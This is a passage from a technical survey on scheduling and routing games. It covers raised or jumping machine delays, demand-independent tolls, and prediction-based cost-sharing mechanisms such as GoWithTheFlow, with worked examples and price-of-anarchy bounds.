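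Predictions of running times, or just of their order, could fill part of this gap. Schedulers already use them in settings where jobs have no selfish owners. Lindermayr and Megow (2022), in *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions Revisited*, give the scheduler a predicted priority order and, on unrelated machines, a predicted machine for each job. They measure the error by how much the wrongly ordered pairs increase the weighted sum of completion times. For example, putting a job of length 3 before one of length 1 on a single machine adds 2 to the sum when both jobs have weight 1.

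One algorithm divides the processor's time between the predicted order and a method that needs no prediction. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the division. On a single machine, the algorithm is 1/(1 − λ)-consistent and 2/λ-robust. With λ = 0.2, these factors are 1.25 and 10.

Selfish owners would complicate this scheme by changing machines in response to the predicted order. If the forecast reversed every pair, a machine set to serve the shortest job first would serve the longest first, and on unrelated machines that policy has an unbounded price of anarchy for the makespan. Reserving part of each machine's time for equal sharing might limit the harm from wrong predictions, but the bounds of Lindermayr and Megow would not automatically carry over, because they were proved for a scheduler that decides where every job runs.

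## Raising machine delays when the total load is unknown

When every job on a machine waits for the machine's whole load to finish, there is no service order to change, but a designer can still raise the machine's latency function. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga studied this approach for non-atomic jobs on parallel machines, with an adversary choosing the demand. Their engineered price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio, over all demands, of the total delay at equilibrium, including the added delays, to the minimum total delay under the original latencies. Without intervention, this ratio can be as high as 4/3 for affine latencies.

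### Why the delay has to jump

Raising the latencies never shortens any job's wait at equilibrium if the raised latencies are continuous. At the original equilibrium, all machines in use have the same delay, L, and every empty machine would have a delay of at least L. If raising the latencies changes the loads, some machine must carry more work than before, because the total is the same. Its delay is at least L, since latency never falls with load and the designer can only raise it. With continuous latencies, all machines in use have the same delay, so every job waits at least L. If the loads stay the same, the delays cannot fall either.

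For example, take two machines with latencies x and x + 1 and a demand of 1. The best assignment puts 0.75 on machine 1. Suppose the designer tries to hold the load there by making the delay on machine 1 rise steeply but continuously, from 0.75 to 2 as its load goes from 0.75 to 0.76. Jobs keep joining machine 1 until its delay matches that of machine 2, which happens at a load between 0.75 and 0.76. The loads are almost optimal, but every job waits about 1.25, so the total delay is about 1.25, compared with 1 if the designer had done nothing.

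A jump at 0.75 avoids this, because no job then incurs the raised delay. The proof requires continuity only at the equilibrium loads, so a mechanism can reduce the cost only at demands where some machine's load is exactly at a jump.

### Equilibrium with jumps

Under the usual definition of a non-atomic equilibrium, which goes back to the transport researcher John Wardrop, no job is on a machine whose current delay is higher than another machine's. Such an equilibrium may not exist when a delay function jumps. In the example, jobs on machine 2 wait longer than those on machine 1 if the load on machine 1 is at most 0.75. A larger load triggers the raised delay on machine 1, and if that delay is high enough, jobs there wait longer than those on machine 2.

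Bernstein and Smith (1994), in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*, addressed this problem because some proposals for road pricing used tolls that rise in steps. Their user equilibrium compares a job's current delay with the delay it would find after moving. On parallel machines with loads f, the condition for every machine i in use and every other machine j is

ℓ̂ᵢ(fᵢ) ≤ lim inf ℓ̂ⱼ(fⱼ + ε) as ε falls to 0,

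where ε is the amount of work that moves and "lim inf" is the lowest value that the delay approaches. When latencies are continuous, this is the same as Wardrop's condition.

The latency at the threshold must be the lower of the two values, a property called lower semicontinuity. If machine 1 had the raised delay at a load of exactly 0.75, there would be no equilibrium at a demand of 1. At any lower load, some jobs would gain by moving to machine 1, and at 0.75 some would gain by leaving it. The mechanisms of Christodoulou and colleagues all use the lower value, which guarantees a user equilibrium at every demand. Their latencies also never decrease as load grows, so these equilibria are stable even when small groups of jobs move together.

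### Two machines

Let the latencies be a₁x + b₁ and a₂x + b₂, where machine 1 is faster when empty. Selfish jobs start to use machine 2 when demand reaches D = (b₂ − b₁)/a₁, and a planner would start using it at D/2. The instance's difficulty depends on R = a₁/a₂, which measures how much more steeply machine 1 slows down under load than machine 2.

The simple mechanism of Christodoulou and colleagues either does nothing or caps machine 1 at a load of D/2. Without the cap, the ratio is at most (4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R), which grows with R. With the cap, costs are optimal up to a demand of D/2. Beyond that, all additional work goes to machine 2, while an optimal assignment would split it between the machines. The ratio still never exceeds 1 + 1/R, which is close to 1 if machine 2 can absorb much more work than machine 1. Both bounds equal 5/4 at R = 4, so using the cap only when R is greater than 4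 gives an engineered price of anarchy of 5/4.

The cap is harmful at high demands, when both machines should share the extra work. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore replaced the infinite delay with a finite one, so that jobs eventually use the machine again. Machine 1 keeps its original latency up to a load x₁, has a constant latency of ℓ₁(x₂) from there until its load reaches x₂, and then returns to its original latency. They leave the latencies unchanged when R is at most 96/53, or about 1.81.

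Their formulas for R = 2.1, with latencies x and x/2.1 + 1, put the jump at a load of about 0.976 and raise the delay to about 1.242. This leads to the following behaviour as demand grows:

| Demand | What the jobs do | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | all use machine 1, as a planner would want | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.976 | all use machine 1, though a planner would use both | rises to 1.192 |
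| 0.976 to 1.484 | extra work goes to machine 2 | falls to 1.024 |
| just above 1.484 | machine 1 passes its threshold and every job waits 1.242 | leaps to 1.192 |
| 1.484 to 1.75 | extra work goes to machine 1 | falls to 1.08 |
| above 1.75 | the same as without a mechanism | falls towards 1 |

Without the mechanism, the ratio would peak at 1.204 for a demand of 1. The gain is small, but this pair is close to the hardest one. With a smaller R, selfish scheduling is less inefficient even without the mechanism, and with a larger R, the jump is more effective. Over all pairs of affine machines, the engineered price of anarchy is at most 1.192.

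The same pair of machines shows why no mechanism can do much better. To get below a ratio of 1.2 at a demand of 1, the designer must hold machine 1 at some load s below 1. All work stays on machine 1 until demand reaches s, so a high s gives a high ratio at that demand. At higher demands, the designer can keep the extra work out of machine 1 forever, but then the ratio approaches 1 + 1/R, or about 1.48. Otherwise, the designer must let more work in at some demand r*, when machine 2 carries r* − s. The raised delay on machine 1 must then be at least ℓ₂(r* − s), or jobs would have moved there earlier. Every job therefore waits at least that long once the load on machine 1 passes s, and a low s makes this wait longer. Even the best compromise between the ratios at demands s and r* is at least 1.191. This lower bound covers deterministic mechanisms whose modified latencies never decrease and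 which have an equilibrium at every demand. Whether latencies that sometimes fall with load could do better is an open question.

For roads, Christodoulou and colleagues suggest implementing the finite jump as a speed limit that applies once traffic exceeds the threshold. A cap is harder to implement exactly, but controlling access to the road approximates it, because a queue builds up at the entrance whenever more traffic arrives than the cap allows.

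### Many machines

With more than two machines, the difficulty comes from machines that are slow when empty but whose delay increases very little as work is added. A machine with latency ax + b has capacity 1/a, and the machines are numbered from lowest to highest delay when empty. Christodoulou and colleagues call machine j super-efficient if its capacity is more than a chosen multiple of the combined capacity of all the machines before it. A planner would send a large share of the work to such a machine, but selfish jobs would start using it too late as the load grows. The mechanism therefore caps all the earlier machines at the loads they have when a planner would first use machine j. It then treats the remaining machines in the same way.

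If there are no super-efficient machines, every machine's equilibrium load is less than twice its optimal load, which keeps the ratio strictly below 4/3. If there is a super-efficient machine, the caps send too much work to the later machines, but only by a factor close to 1 when the chosen multiple is large. The designer fixes the multiples one at a time, starting from the last machine, and makes each large enough to keep the total ratio below 4/3.

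The recursion in the proof guarantees only a tiny improvement over 4/3, less than one ten-millionth for three machines. Each additional machine needs a much larger multiple, and large multiples weaken the bound for the case without super-efficient machines. The true ratio may be lower, but the proof does not give a single constant below 4/3 that holds for every number of machines.

Wang, Yeh and Chen (2016), in *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing*, found a bound that does not depend on the number of machines. They add a constant extra delay, or tax, to the earlier machines shortly before selfish jobs would start to use a new one. The loads on the earlier machines then stay constant for a while as the extra work goes to the new machine. Unlike the finite jump above, the tax stays in place at all higher demands. They write it as a function of the total flow, but a step at the right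 load on each machine has the same effect, so the machines need no global information. For two machines, the permanent steps still achieve 1.192.

For more machines, the bound of Wang and colleagues depends on how far apart the demands are at which selfish jobs start to use each new machine. If each of these demands is at least 1 + ε times the one before, with ε at most 1, the engineered price of anarchy is below

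4/3 − (1/3)(ε/3)³.

If the demands at least double each time, this is 4/3 − 1/81, or about 1.321, even with a thousand machines. If they are only 10% apart, the improvement over 4/3 is about 0.00001.

Similar machines are a problem for this bound, but the designer can sometimes avoid it by treating them as one. Wang and colleagues considered groups of machines, such as motorways and local roads, whose opening demands differ by at most 5% within a group and at least 20-fold between groups. They first raise the delays slightly to make the machines in each group equivalent, which multiplies the ratio by at most 1.05. Then they tax the merged machines, for which the ratio is at most 1.22, giving an overall bound of 1.281. They left open whether some constant below 4/3 holds for all sets of parallel affine machines. In 2026, Christodoulou and colleagues still described parallel links with affine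 latencies as the only setting with positive results for an adversarial demand.

### When one jump is right at every demand

These bounds are for the worst case over all machines, and some pairs of machines are much easier. In Pigou's network, machine 1 has latency x and machine 2 has a constant delay of 1. The marginal cost on machine 1 is 2x, so whatever the total load, a planner fills machine 1 up to a load of 1/2 and sends any remainder to machine 2.

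The designer can enforce this assignment by raising the delay on machine 1 to just above 1 once its load exceeds 1/2. If the raised delay were exactly 1, jobs would be indifferent between the machines, and some might crowd onto machine 1. If demand is 1/2 or less, all jobs use machine 1 and the increase has no effect. If demand is higher, half a unit uses machine 1 and the rest uses machine 2, where the delay is 1. No job incurs the raised delay, so the cost is optimal at every demand and a forecast could not improve it. This network has the worst price of anarchy among affine latencies, 4/3, but its engineered price of anarchy is 1.

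A toll can do the same if the money does not count toward the total cost. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini showed in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) that a fixed toll of 1/2 on machine 1 leads to the optimal assignment at every demand. Jobs choose machine 1 until its load reaches 1/2, and any further jobs choose machine 2.

The usual marginal-cost toll is less reliable because it depends on the expected demand. A designer who expects a demand of 1/4 in Pigou's network would set a toll of 1/4. If the demand turns out to be 1, three quarters of the jobs use machine 1 and the total delay is 0.8125 instead of 0.75. In other networks, such a toll can be worse than none. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the example of Braess's network, which has two routes and a free shortcut between them. Tolls set for a demand of 1 drive traffic away from the shortcut. If the demand is only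 1/2, each traveller's delay is 1.25, compared with 1 without tolls.

They then worked out when a fixed toll can be right at every demand. It always can if every latency has the form t + axᵝ, with the same exponent β on all the links. The US Bureau of Public Roads uses this form for travel times. The marginal cost is then t + (β + 1)axᵝ, and dividing it by β + 1 gives

ℓ(x) − βt/(β + 1).

A planner equalises this quantity across the machines in use. It equals the ordinary delay minus a discount that does not depend on the load, so selfish jobs given the discount choose the optimal assignment whatever the demand. On parallel machines, adding the same charge to every machine does not affect the jobs' choices, so the designer can turn the discounts into tolls that are never negative. In networks with cycles, some tolls may have to be negative.

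The condition on the latencies is tight. If c(x) is any other smooth, strictly increasing latency for which xc(x) is strictly convex, then for some constant b, no fixed toll is optimal at every demand for two links with latencies c(x) and c(x) + b. Such a toll can also fail to exist when two links have different exponents.

### When the right jump moves with the demand

The machines with latencies x and x + 1 meet this condition, and the right toll on machine 1 is again 1/2. But under the rules for coordination mechanisms, the toll is a delay and counts in full toward the total. At a demand of 1, it splits the jobs optimally, but every job has a latency of 1.25, so the total is 1.25, compared with 1 without the delay. A constant extra delay is a continuous change, so it can never help.

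A jump could avoid this cost, but it would have to be in a different place for each demand. The optimal load on machine 1 is r/2 + 1/4 for any demand r above 1/2:

| Demand | Optimal load on machine 1, if machine 2 has latency 1 | Optimal load on machine 1, if machine 2 has latency x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A jump in machine 1's latency holds its load fixed while demand grows, which works well when machine 2 has constant delay. If machine 2's delay also grows with its load, the optimal split adds work to both machines as demand grows, so a jump at load s gives the optimal split only when demand is 2s − 1/2. Adding more jumps does not solve the problem, because the mechanism would need a jump at every load that machine 1 passes through to be optimal at every demand, and a latency function that never decreases can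 have only countably many jumps.

For this pair, a jump fixed without a forecast cannot improve the worst-case ratio. Without intervention, the ratio peaks at 8/7, at a demand of 1. To lower it at that demand, the designer must hold machine 1 at some load s below 1. The designer must also let more work onto machine 1 at some higher demand r*, since otherwise the ratio approaches 2 as demand grows. At r*, every job then waits at least 1 + r* − s. This is more than r*, the wait if all the work were on machine 1. Putting all the work there already costs at least 8/7 of the optimum at demands of 1 or more, so the ratio at r* is above 8/7.

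## Sharing machine costs with a prediction of how many jobs will come

*Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions* (Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first mechanism to use a forecast in a scheduling game. The mechanism divides machine costs among users and does not change delays. Each machine's cost depends on how many users it has, and a cost-sharing protocol, which the designer fixes in advance, divides that cost among them. Every user has one job of the same size and picks the machine where its share is lowest. The designer has a forecast n̂ of the number of users but must set the protocol before the true number n is known. Because the number of users is an integer, this forecast can be exactly right, while a forecast of a continuous load almost never is.

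### How a protocol divides a cost

In this section, the social cost is the sum of the machines' costs, not the total delay. If a machine costs 3 to run for up to four users, then four users on it add 3 to the social cost, however they split it. In the delay games of the earlier sections, each of the x jobs on a machine has delay ℓ(x), so their total delay is xℓ(x). A delay game is therefore the special case in which a machine costs xℓ(x) and its users split that cost evenly. No delay game corresponds to a flat fee, because an even share of the fee falls with each new user, while delays never fall as load grows.

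When machines charge flat fees, splitting each fee evenly among a machine's users can make them pay far more than necessary. Suppose n users share a machine with a fee of n, and a machine with a fee of 1 is empty. Each user pays 1 and would also pay 1 after moving alone, so nobody has a reason to move. In total, they pay n times what they would if they all moved.

Gkatzelis and colleagues use an ordered protocol instead. The designer ranks all potential users, and each user pays the amount it adds to its machine's cost when that machine's users are added in rank order. If a machine costs 1 for up to two users and 10 for three, three users pay 1, 0 and 9 in rank order. A user's share does not depend on lower-ranked users, so the users can choose machines one at a time from the top of the ranking, and the game always has an equilibrium. The shares are unequal, but the designer can redraw the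 ranking at random or rotate it from day to day.

A scheduling policy also determines how the sum of the completion times on a machine is divided among the jobs. Under equal sharing of the processor, jobs of sizes 1 and 3 finish at times 2 and 4, which add up to 6. Alone on the machine, they would finish at 1 and 3. The Shapley value, a term from economics, assigns each job the average of what it adds to the total over all orders of arrival. The small job adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2. The large job adds 3 or 5, an average of 4. These averages equal the two completion times under equal sharing.

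The connection is useful because Shapley shares always give the game a potential function, so it has an equilibrium without randomisation. A designer of scheduling policies can choose the total each machine imposes on its jobs and use the Shapley value to set the individual completion times. The one extra condition, which does not apply to splitting a bill, is that a machine cannot finish a job before doing the work.

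### Overcharging

A budget-balanced protocol collects exactly the machine's cost, while a protocol with overcharging may collect more by replacing the cost function c with a higher one, ĉ, and dividing that among the jobs. As with raised delays, the extra charges count in full toward the social cost.

Overcharging helps even a designer who knows exactly who will come. Suppose four users can share a machine that costs slightly more than 1 however many use it, or each take one of four single-user machines that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If all four share, someone pays more than 1/4 and leaves for the cheapest single-user machine. Of the remaining three, someone pays more than 1/3 and leaves for the next one, and so on until every user is alone. The total cost is then about 2.08 instead of about 1. With n users, the ratio between these two totals grows like log n, and no budget-balanced division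 can prevent it.

With overcharging, the designer makes the single-user machines so expensive that everyone stays on the shared machine and nobody pays the raised price. *Cost-Sharing Methods for Scheduling Games under Uncertainty* (Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and Sgouritsa, 2017) shows that overcharging achieves a price of anarchy of 1 for any cost functions if the designer knows the users.

### What is lost when the number is unknown

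They mainly studied resource-aware protocols. On each machine, such a protocol may use the list of that machine's users and the cost functions of all the machines, but no information about users on other machines, including how many there are. Coordination mechanisms work under much the same restriction.

For some cost functions the restriction does little harm. If each additional user adds at least as much cost as the one before, the ordered protocol reaches the optimum. If each adds strictly less than the one before, the optimal assignment puts all users on one machine, and another resource-aware protocol achieves this. For a mixture of the two types, Christodoulou and colleagues used overcharging to get a price of anarchy of at most 2.

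The ordered protocol can perform badly when machines charge a flat fee up to a fixed capacity. Suppose there are 100 single-user machines that cost 1 each and one shared machine that costs 10 and holds up to 100 users. If 100 users come, it is cheapest for all of them to use the shared machine, for a total of 10. But under the ordered protocol, the first user on the shared machine would pay the full 10, so each user prefers a single-user machine. The total is then 100, ten times the optimum.

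The designer can raise the price of the single machines, but no choice of prices is safe:

- If the designer raises at least 51 of them to 10 or more, then 200 users may come. They need every place, so they pay at least 510 + 49 + 10 = 569, when 110 would have been enough. The ratio is 5.2.
- Otherwise at least 50 single machines still cost less than 10. Then as many users may come as there are such machines, and each can occupy one. They pay at least 50, when the shared machine would have cost 10, so the ratio is at least 5.

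In the second case, the protocol might let a user join another's single machine for free and charge the occupant the full cost, so the users might never settle one to a machine. Christodoulou and colleagues ruled this out by going back to the 200 users. The protocol must have an equilibrium for them, and that equilibrium fills every place, so no user on a cheap single machine gains by moving to another user's cheap single machine. If everyone else is removed, the shares on the cheap machines stay the same because they depend only on who is there, and every other machine costs a lone user at least 10. The remaining users therefore stay put.

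With m single machines and a shared machine that costs √m, the same argument gives a price of anarchy of order √n for every resource-aware protocol that always has an equilibrium, even if the protocol can overcharge. For budget-balanced protocols, the bound is of order n.

The best known guarantee is also of order n, and it has a short proof. If an equilibrium differs from the optimum, some machine has fewer users than it would have in the optimum. Any user could move there and pay at most that machine's whole cost in the optimum. So no user pays more than the optimal total cost, and n users together pay at most n times that. Nobody has closed the gap between √n and n.

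These bounds need many machines. For two machines, Christodoulou and colleagues found a budget-balanced protocol that guarantees a factor of 2 for any cost functions. The highest-ranked user on machine 1 pays that machine's full cost, the lowest-ranked user on machine 2 pays the full cost of machine 2, and everyone else pays nothing. They also showed that no resource-aware protocol can guarantee less than about 1.37 on two machines, because a price that is right when there are two users is wrong when there is only one.

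Earlier work got around the limit by giving the protocol some reliable information about the users. Gkatzelis, Pountourakis and Sgouritsa (2021), in *Resource-Aware Cost-Sharing Mechanisms with Priors*, assumed that two particular users are certain to come and used them as enforcers. The protocol sets their charges so that, when other users have filled a machine that ought to be empty, an enforcer gains by joining and overfilling it, which drives the others out. This gives a constant price of anarchy as long as adding one user never multiplies a machine's cost by more than a constant. If instead each user comes with a known probability, the expected ratio is at most on the order of the logarithm of the expected number of users. The 2022 paper needs only a single number, which may be wrong, and allows any cost function that never decreases.

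### Why not enforce the predicted optimum?

In an example with two machines, machine 1 costs 1 for up to two users and 10 for more, and machine 2 costs 3 for up to four users and 20 for more. For three users, the optimal assignment puts everyone on machine 2 at a cost of 3, because splitting them costs 4 and putting everyone on machine 1 costs 10.

A designer who trusts a forecast of 3 can enforce this by making machine 1 prohibitively expensive from the first user on. If three users come, the outcome is optimal. If only two come, they should share machine 1 at a cost of 1, but the high price keeps them on machine 2 at a cost of 3, so an error of one user triples the cost. With other numbers, the increase can be arbitrarily large. If machine 2 cost 1,000, and machine 1 cost 5,000 for three or more users, the same error would multiply the cost by 1,000.

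The forecast does so much harm here because the optimum changes completely when a third user arrives, with the best load on machine 1 falling from 2 to 0. Gkatzelis and colleagues therefore aim for a slightly worse assignment that changes gradually. They take it from an online algorithm, which places users one at a time and never moves them, so its loads can only grow as more users come. If the designer allows each machine the load that the algorithm would give it for n̂ users, the algorithm's assignment for fewer users also fits.

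### GoWithTheFlow

The algorithm, GoWithTheFlow, extends one that Gkatzelis and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper for parallel machines. It first rescales all costs so that the optimum for one user is 1, then works in rounds whose budgets double. In round k, it finds the largest number of users that a planner could serve for less than 2ᵏ and uses the planner's loads for that number as the round's targets. Each new user goes to a machine that is still below its target for the earliest round with an unmet target.

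In the example, a planner can serve two users at a cost below 2, both on machine 1. At a cost below 4, the planner can serve four users, all on machine 2. At a cost below 8, the planner can serve six users, two on machine 1 and four on machine 2. The algorithm therefore sends the first two users to machine 1 and the next four to machine 2. From the seventh user on, the planner's cheapest solution is to put everyone on machine 1 at a cost of 10, and the algorithm sends new users there too.

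| Users | Optimal loads (machine 1, machine 2) | Optimal cost | GoWithTheFlow loads | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 3 | 2, 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 3 | 2, 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 4 | 2, 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 4 | 2, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7, 0 | 10 | 3, 4 | 13 | 1.3 |

When the forecast is three users, the thresholds are 2 and 1. These thresholds lead to a cost one third above the optimum if three users come, but they allow the best assignment if two come.

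The algorithm never costs more than 4 times the optimum. Suppose n users come, and round k is the first whose targets add up to at least n. The algorithm never goes beyond round k, because while it has placed fewer than n users, some machine is below its round-k target. Each machine's load is therefore at most its largest target in rounds 1 to k, and its cost is at most the sum of its costs at those targets. Over all machines, round 1 contributes less than 2, round 2 less than 4, and so on, for a total of less than 2ᵏ⁺¹. The optimum for n users is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹, since otherwise round k − 1 would have been enough. The ratio of these bounds is 4. One factor of 2 comes from including the costs of all the earlier rounds, and the other arises because the optimum may be only half of the last round's budget.

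The algorithm can come close to this bound. Suppose large machines cost 1.9 for up to 10 users, 3.9 for up to 100 and 7.9 for up to 1,000, while smaller ones cost 1 for one user, 2 for up to 11 and 4 for up to 111. If 111 users come, the optimum is to open only the 111-user machine, at a cost of 4. The algorithm instead fills the first two large machines and opens the third for the last user, at a total cost of 13.7, or 3.4 times the optimum. Each further round of this pattern brings the ratio closer to 4.

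### How large should the penalty be?

Gkatzelis and colleagues enforce the thresholds with a penalty W, set just above c(A(n̂)), the cost of the algorithm's assignment for n̂ users. Each machine keeps its original cost up to its threshold. Beyond the threshold, every extra user raises the cost by at least W, or by more if the original cost requires it. The ordered protocol then divides the resulting costs.

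With a forecast of 3 in the two-machine example, c(A(n̂)) is 4, so W is just above 4. The shares, ignoring the tiny excess, are:

| Position in rank order on the machine | Machine 1, original | Machine 1, with penalty | Machine 2, original | Machine 2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If three users come, the first two take machine 1 and pay 1 and 0, and the third takes machine 2 and pays 3. The total is 4, while the optimal cost is 3. If two come, they share machine 1, which is optimal. If six come, the last three each pay a penalty of 4 on machine 2. The total is then 16, although a planner could serve all six for 4.

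This two-machine example illustrates how the thresholds behave but not their benefit, because the ordered protocol without the penalty leads to the same assignments and charges 4 for six users instead of 16.

The example with 100 single machines and one shared machine does show it. Suppose the forecast is 100 users. The algorithm assigns the first seven to single machines, because a planner would do the same with budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and the other 93 to the shared machine. The total cost is 17, so W is just above 17. Seven single machines keep their price of 1, and the other 93 single machines now cost 17. The eighth user therefore prefers to open the shared machine for 10, and the remaining 92 users join it for free.

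| Users who come (forecast 100) | Optimal cost | Total charges with the forecast | Ratio | Total charges under the plain ordered protocol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 17 | 1.7 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 | 1.7 | 100 | 10 |
| 101 | 11 | 34 | 3.1 | 110 | 10 |
| 105 | 15 | 102 | 6.8 | 110 | 7.3 |
| 110 | 20 | 187 | 9.4 | 110 | 5.5 |

A penalty that is too low would be worse than none. If W were 2, the eighth user would rather pay 2 for a single machine than 10 for the shared one, and so would every later user. A hundred users would then pay 7 + 186 = 193, nearly twice what they pay without a penalty. A very high W would keep users within the thresholds when the forecast is right or too high. But with W = 1,000, a single unexpected user would raise the total cost to 1,017, when the optimum is 11.

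Gkatzelis and colleagues settle this by bounding what a user could have to pay for a place below a threshold. A user never pays more than the whole cost of the machine at its threshold, which is at most c(A(n̂)). A penalty just above c(A(n̂)) is therefore always enough to make a user prefer an open place, whatever the cost functions. A lower penalty might be enough in a particular instance. Here, any penalty above 10 would work.

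### The bound and where it comes from

Let δ = |n − n̂| be the error of the forecast. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy of their mechanism is at most

min{4(δ + 1), 4n}.

When the forecast is too high, no machine exceeds its threshold at equilibrium. If one did, some other machine would be below its threshold, and a user paying the penalty could move there for less than W. The equilibrium may differ from A(n), the algorithm's assignment for the n users who actually came. But the thresholds have only δ more places than A(n), so at most δ users can be outside it. Each of these users pays at most c(A(n)), because some machine has fewer users than A(n) gives it, and moving there costs at most c(A(n)). The users inside A(n) together pay at most c(A(n)). Since c(A(n)) is less than 4 times the optimum, the total is at most (δ + 1)·c(A(n)), which is less than 4(δ + 1) times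 the optimum.

The argument depends on the thresholds for n̂ users leaving room for the assignment for n users. If the thresholds were taken from the optimum, a dissatisfied user might face a penalty in the place it ought to move to, as on machine 1 in the example.

When the forecast is too low, the users fill every threshold by the same reasoning, so exactly δ users are above a threshold. Each of these users pays at most about c(A(n)), because the penalty W is just above c(A(n̂)) and serving more users never costs the algorithm less. The total is again at most (δ + 1)·c(A(n)). In both cases no user pays more than about c(A(n)), so n users pay at most n times that, which gives the bound of 4n.

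Because the proof covers every equilibrium, this guarantee is a PoA-consistency of 4 and a PoA-robustness of 4n. It weakens gradually as the prediction error grows.

The error δ is the number of users by which the forecast is off, so the same percentage error gives a weaker guarantee when more users come. If a million users come and the forecast is off by 1%, then δ is 10,000 and the bound is about 40,000. The bound of 4(δ + 1) improves on the simple guarantee of n only if the forecast is off by less than about a quarter of the users. The lower bound without a forecast also does not rule out a protocol with a ratio of order √n. If there were one with a ratio of exactly √n, then for 10,000 users the forecast would have to be off by fewer than 24 users to give a better guarantee.

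The table for 100 single machines shows the same weakness in an actual outcome as well as in a bound. With six more users than predicted, the total cost is 119, and the designer would have done better to ignore the forecast and use the plain ordered protocol. Guessing too high is much safer in this example, because any number of users from 10 to 100 pays a total of 17, against an optimum of 10. An operator could therefore inflate the forecast a little, although the theorem's bound is the same for errors in both directions.

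### From machines to networks

The mechanism also works on series-parallel networks, which are built from single links by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Parallel machines are the simplest case. All users travel from the same start to the same destination, and each link has its own cost function.

The algorithm now has to find a whole path with room on every link, and Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that such a path always exists in these networks. The penalties also add up along a path. If every link charged the full W for exceeding its threshold, a user on a path of ten links might incur ten penalties, and the bound would grow with the path's length.

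They avoid this by dividing the penalty along the structure of the network. Parallel pieces each get the full penalty of the part they belong to, while consecutive pieces split it in proportion to their costs in the algorithm's assignment. For example, if W is 4 and two consecutive links cost 1 and 3 in that assignment, their penalties are 1 and 3. The penalties along any path then add up to W. The bound is the same as for parallel machines, min{4(δ + 1), 4n}.

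The method fails on Braess's network, which has two routes and a shortcut between them. Suppose a single user's cost is 101 on either full route, but only 3 on the path that takes the first half of one route, the shortcut and the second half of the other. The algorithm has to send the first user over the shortcut, because otherwise its cost would be more than 30 times the optimum. When a second user arrives, the optimum is to have one user on each full route, for a total cost of 202. But the first user already occupies a link on each route, and each of these links costs 10,000 once two users share it. So no algorithm that places users irrevocably can stay close to the optimum for both one user and two.

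Gkatzelis and colleagues suggest computing thresholds for the links without committing users to paths. In this network every link would get a threshold of 1, which fits the optimum for two users. They do not know how to turn such thresholds into an equilibrium. The proof would need a new argument that some user gains by moving, and a different way to share the costs.

### When users differ in where they are

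The second half of the paper is about multicast games, in which users at different places in a network all want to connect to one source. Each link has a fixed cost, however many users share it. The designer gets a forecast of the users' locations, because a forecast of their number is not enough here. Under an ordered protocol, the highest-ranked user of a link pays its whole cost, and each user connects by the cheapest path to what higher-ranked users have already paid for. Any ranking guarantees a price of anarchy of order log n, and no budget-balanced resource-aware protocol can do better without a forecast. With the forecast, the designer can choose a good ranking by finding the cheapest tree that connects the predicted locations to the source, walking round it, and ranking the locations in the order they are first visited. Neighbours in the ranking then tend to be close to each other.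 If the users' total distance from their predicted locations is D and the optimal cost is OPT, the price of anarchy is at most min{4 + 6D/OPT, log n}.

The paper extends this to an unknown number of users. The designer's error then has two parts, the distance D between the users and the predicted locations matched to them, and the number δ of users and predicted locations left unmatched. The bound becomes min{4 + 6D/OPT + log δ, log n}, without the log δ term if everything is matched. It holds for whichever matching makes it smallest. A few users in unexpected places can therefore be left unmatched, which adds only a logarithmic term, whereas matching them to distant predictions could make D very large. If the users start from different sources, a prediction cannot bring the ratio down to a constant, because even a protocol with full information about the users cannot achieve a ratio below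 order log n.

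## Jumps in delay set by a prediction of the total load

On the machines with latencies x and x + 1, a jump in machine 1's delay at a load of 0.75 is ideal for a demand of 1 but harmful for a demand of 2. A designer with a forecast of the demand can choose where to put the jump. In their 2025 paper on parallel links, Christodoulou and colleagues worked out what the designer can guarantee if the cost must be optimal whenever the forecast is exactly right. The jobs are non-atomic, the latencies are mostly affine, and r̄ is again the predicted demand.

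A mechanism that meets this requirement is 1-consistent. The requirement is so strict that it determines most of the design, and it also determines how bad the outcome can get when the prediction is wrong.

### The delays that 1-consistency requires

Let the planned load f̄ᵢ be the load that a planner would put on machine i if the demand were r̄. Let L be the longest delay on any machine in use under that plan. With a forecast of 1 for the two machines, the planned loads are 0.75 and 0.25, and L is 1.25, the delay on machine 2.

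Christodoulou and colleagues proved that a mechanism is 1-consistent if and only if it meets two conditions on every machine that the planner would use:

- At the planned load, the delay is the original one: ℓ̂ᵢ(f̄ᵢ) = ℓᵢ(f̄ᵢ).
- Just above the planned load, the delay is at least L: lim inf ℓ̂ᵢ(f̄ᵢ + ε) ≥ L as ε falls to 0.

Both conditions are necessary. If a machine's delay at its planned load were higher than the original delay, its jobs would wait longer than under the plan, and the cost would exceed the optimum. If the delay just above the planned load were below L on some machine, jobs on the slowest machine could reduce their delay by moving there, so the plan would not be an equilibrium.

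The two conditions are also enough to make the plan the only equilibrium when the demand is r̄. In any other assignment, at least one machine has more than its planned load and another has less. The jobs on the overfull machine wait longer than L. If the planner would use that machine, this follows from the second condition, because the modified latencies in the paper rise strictly with load. If the planner would leave it empty, its delay is at least L even without any jobs, since otherwise the planner would have used it. The underfull machine has a delay of at most L, so jobs would move to it from the overfull one.

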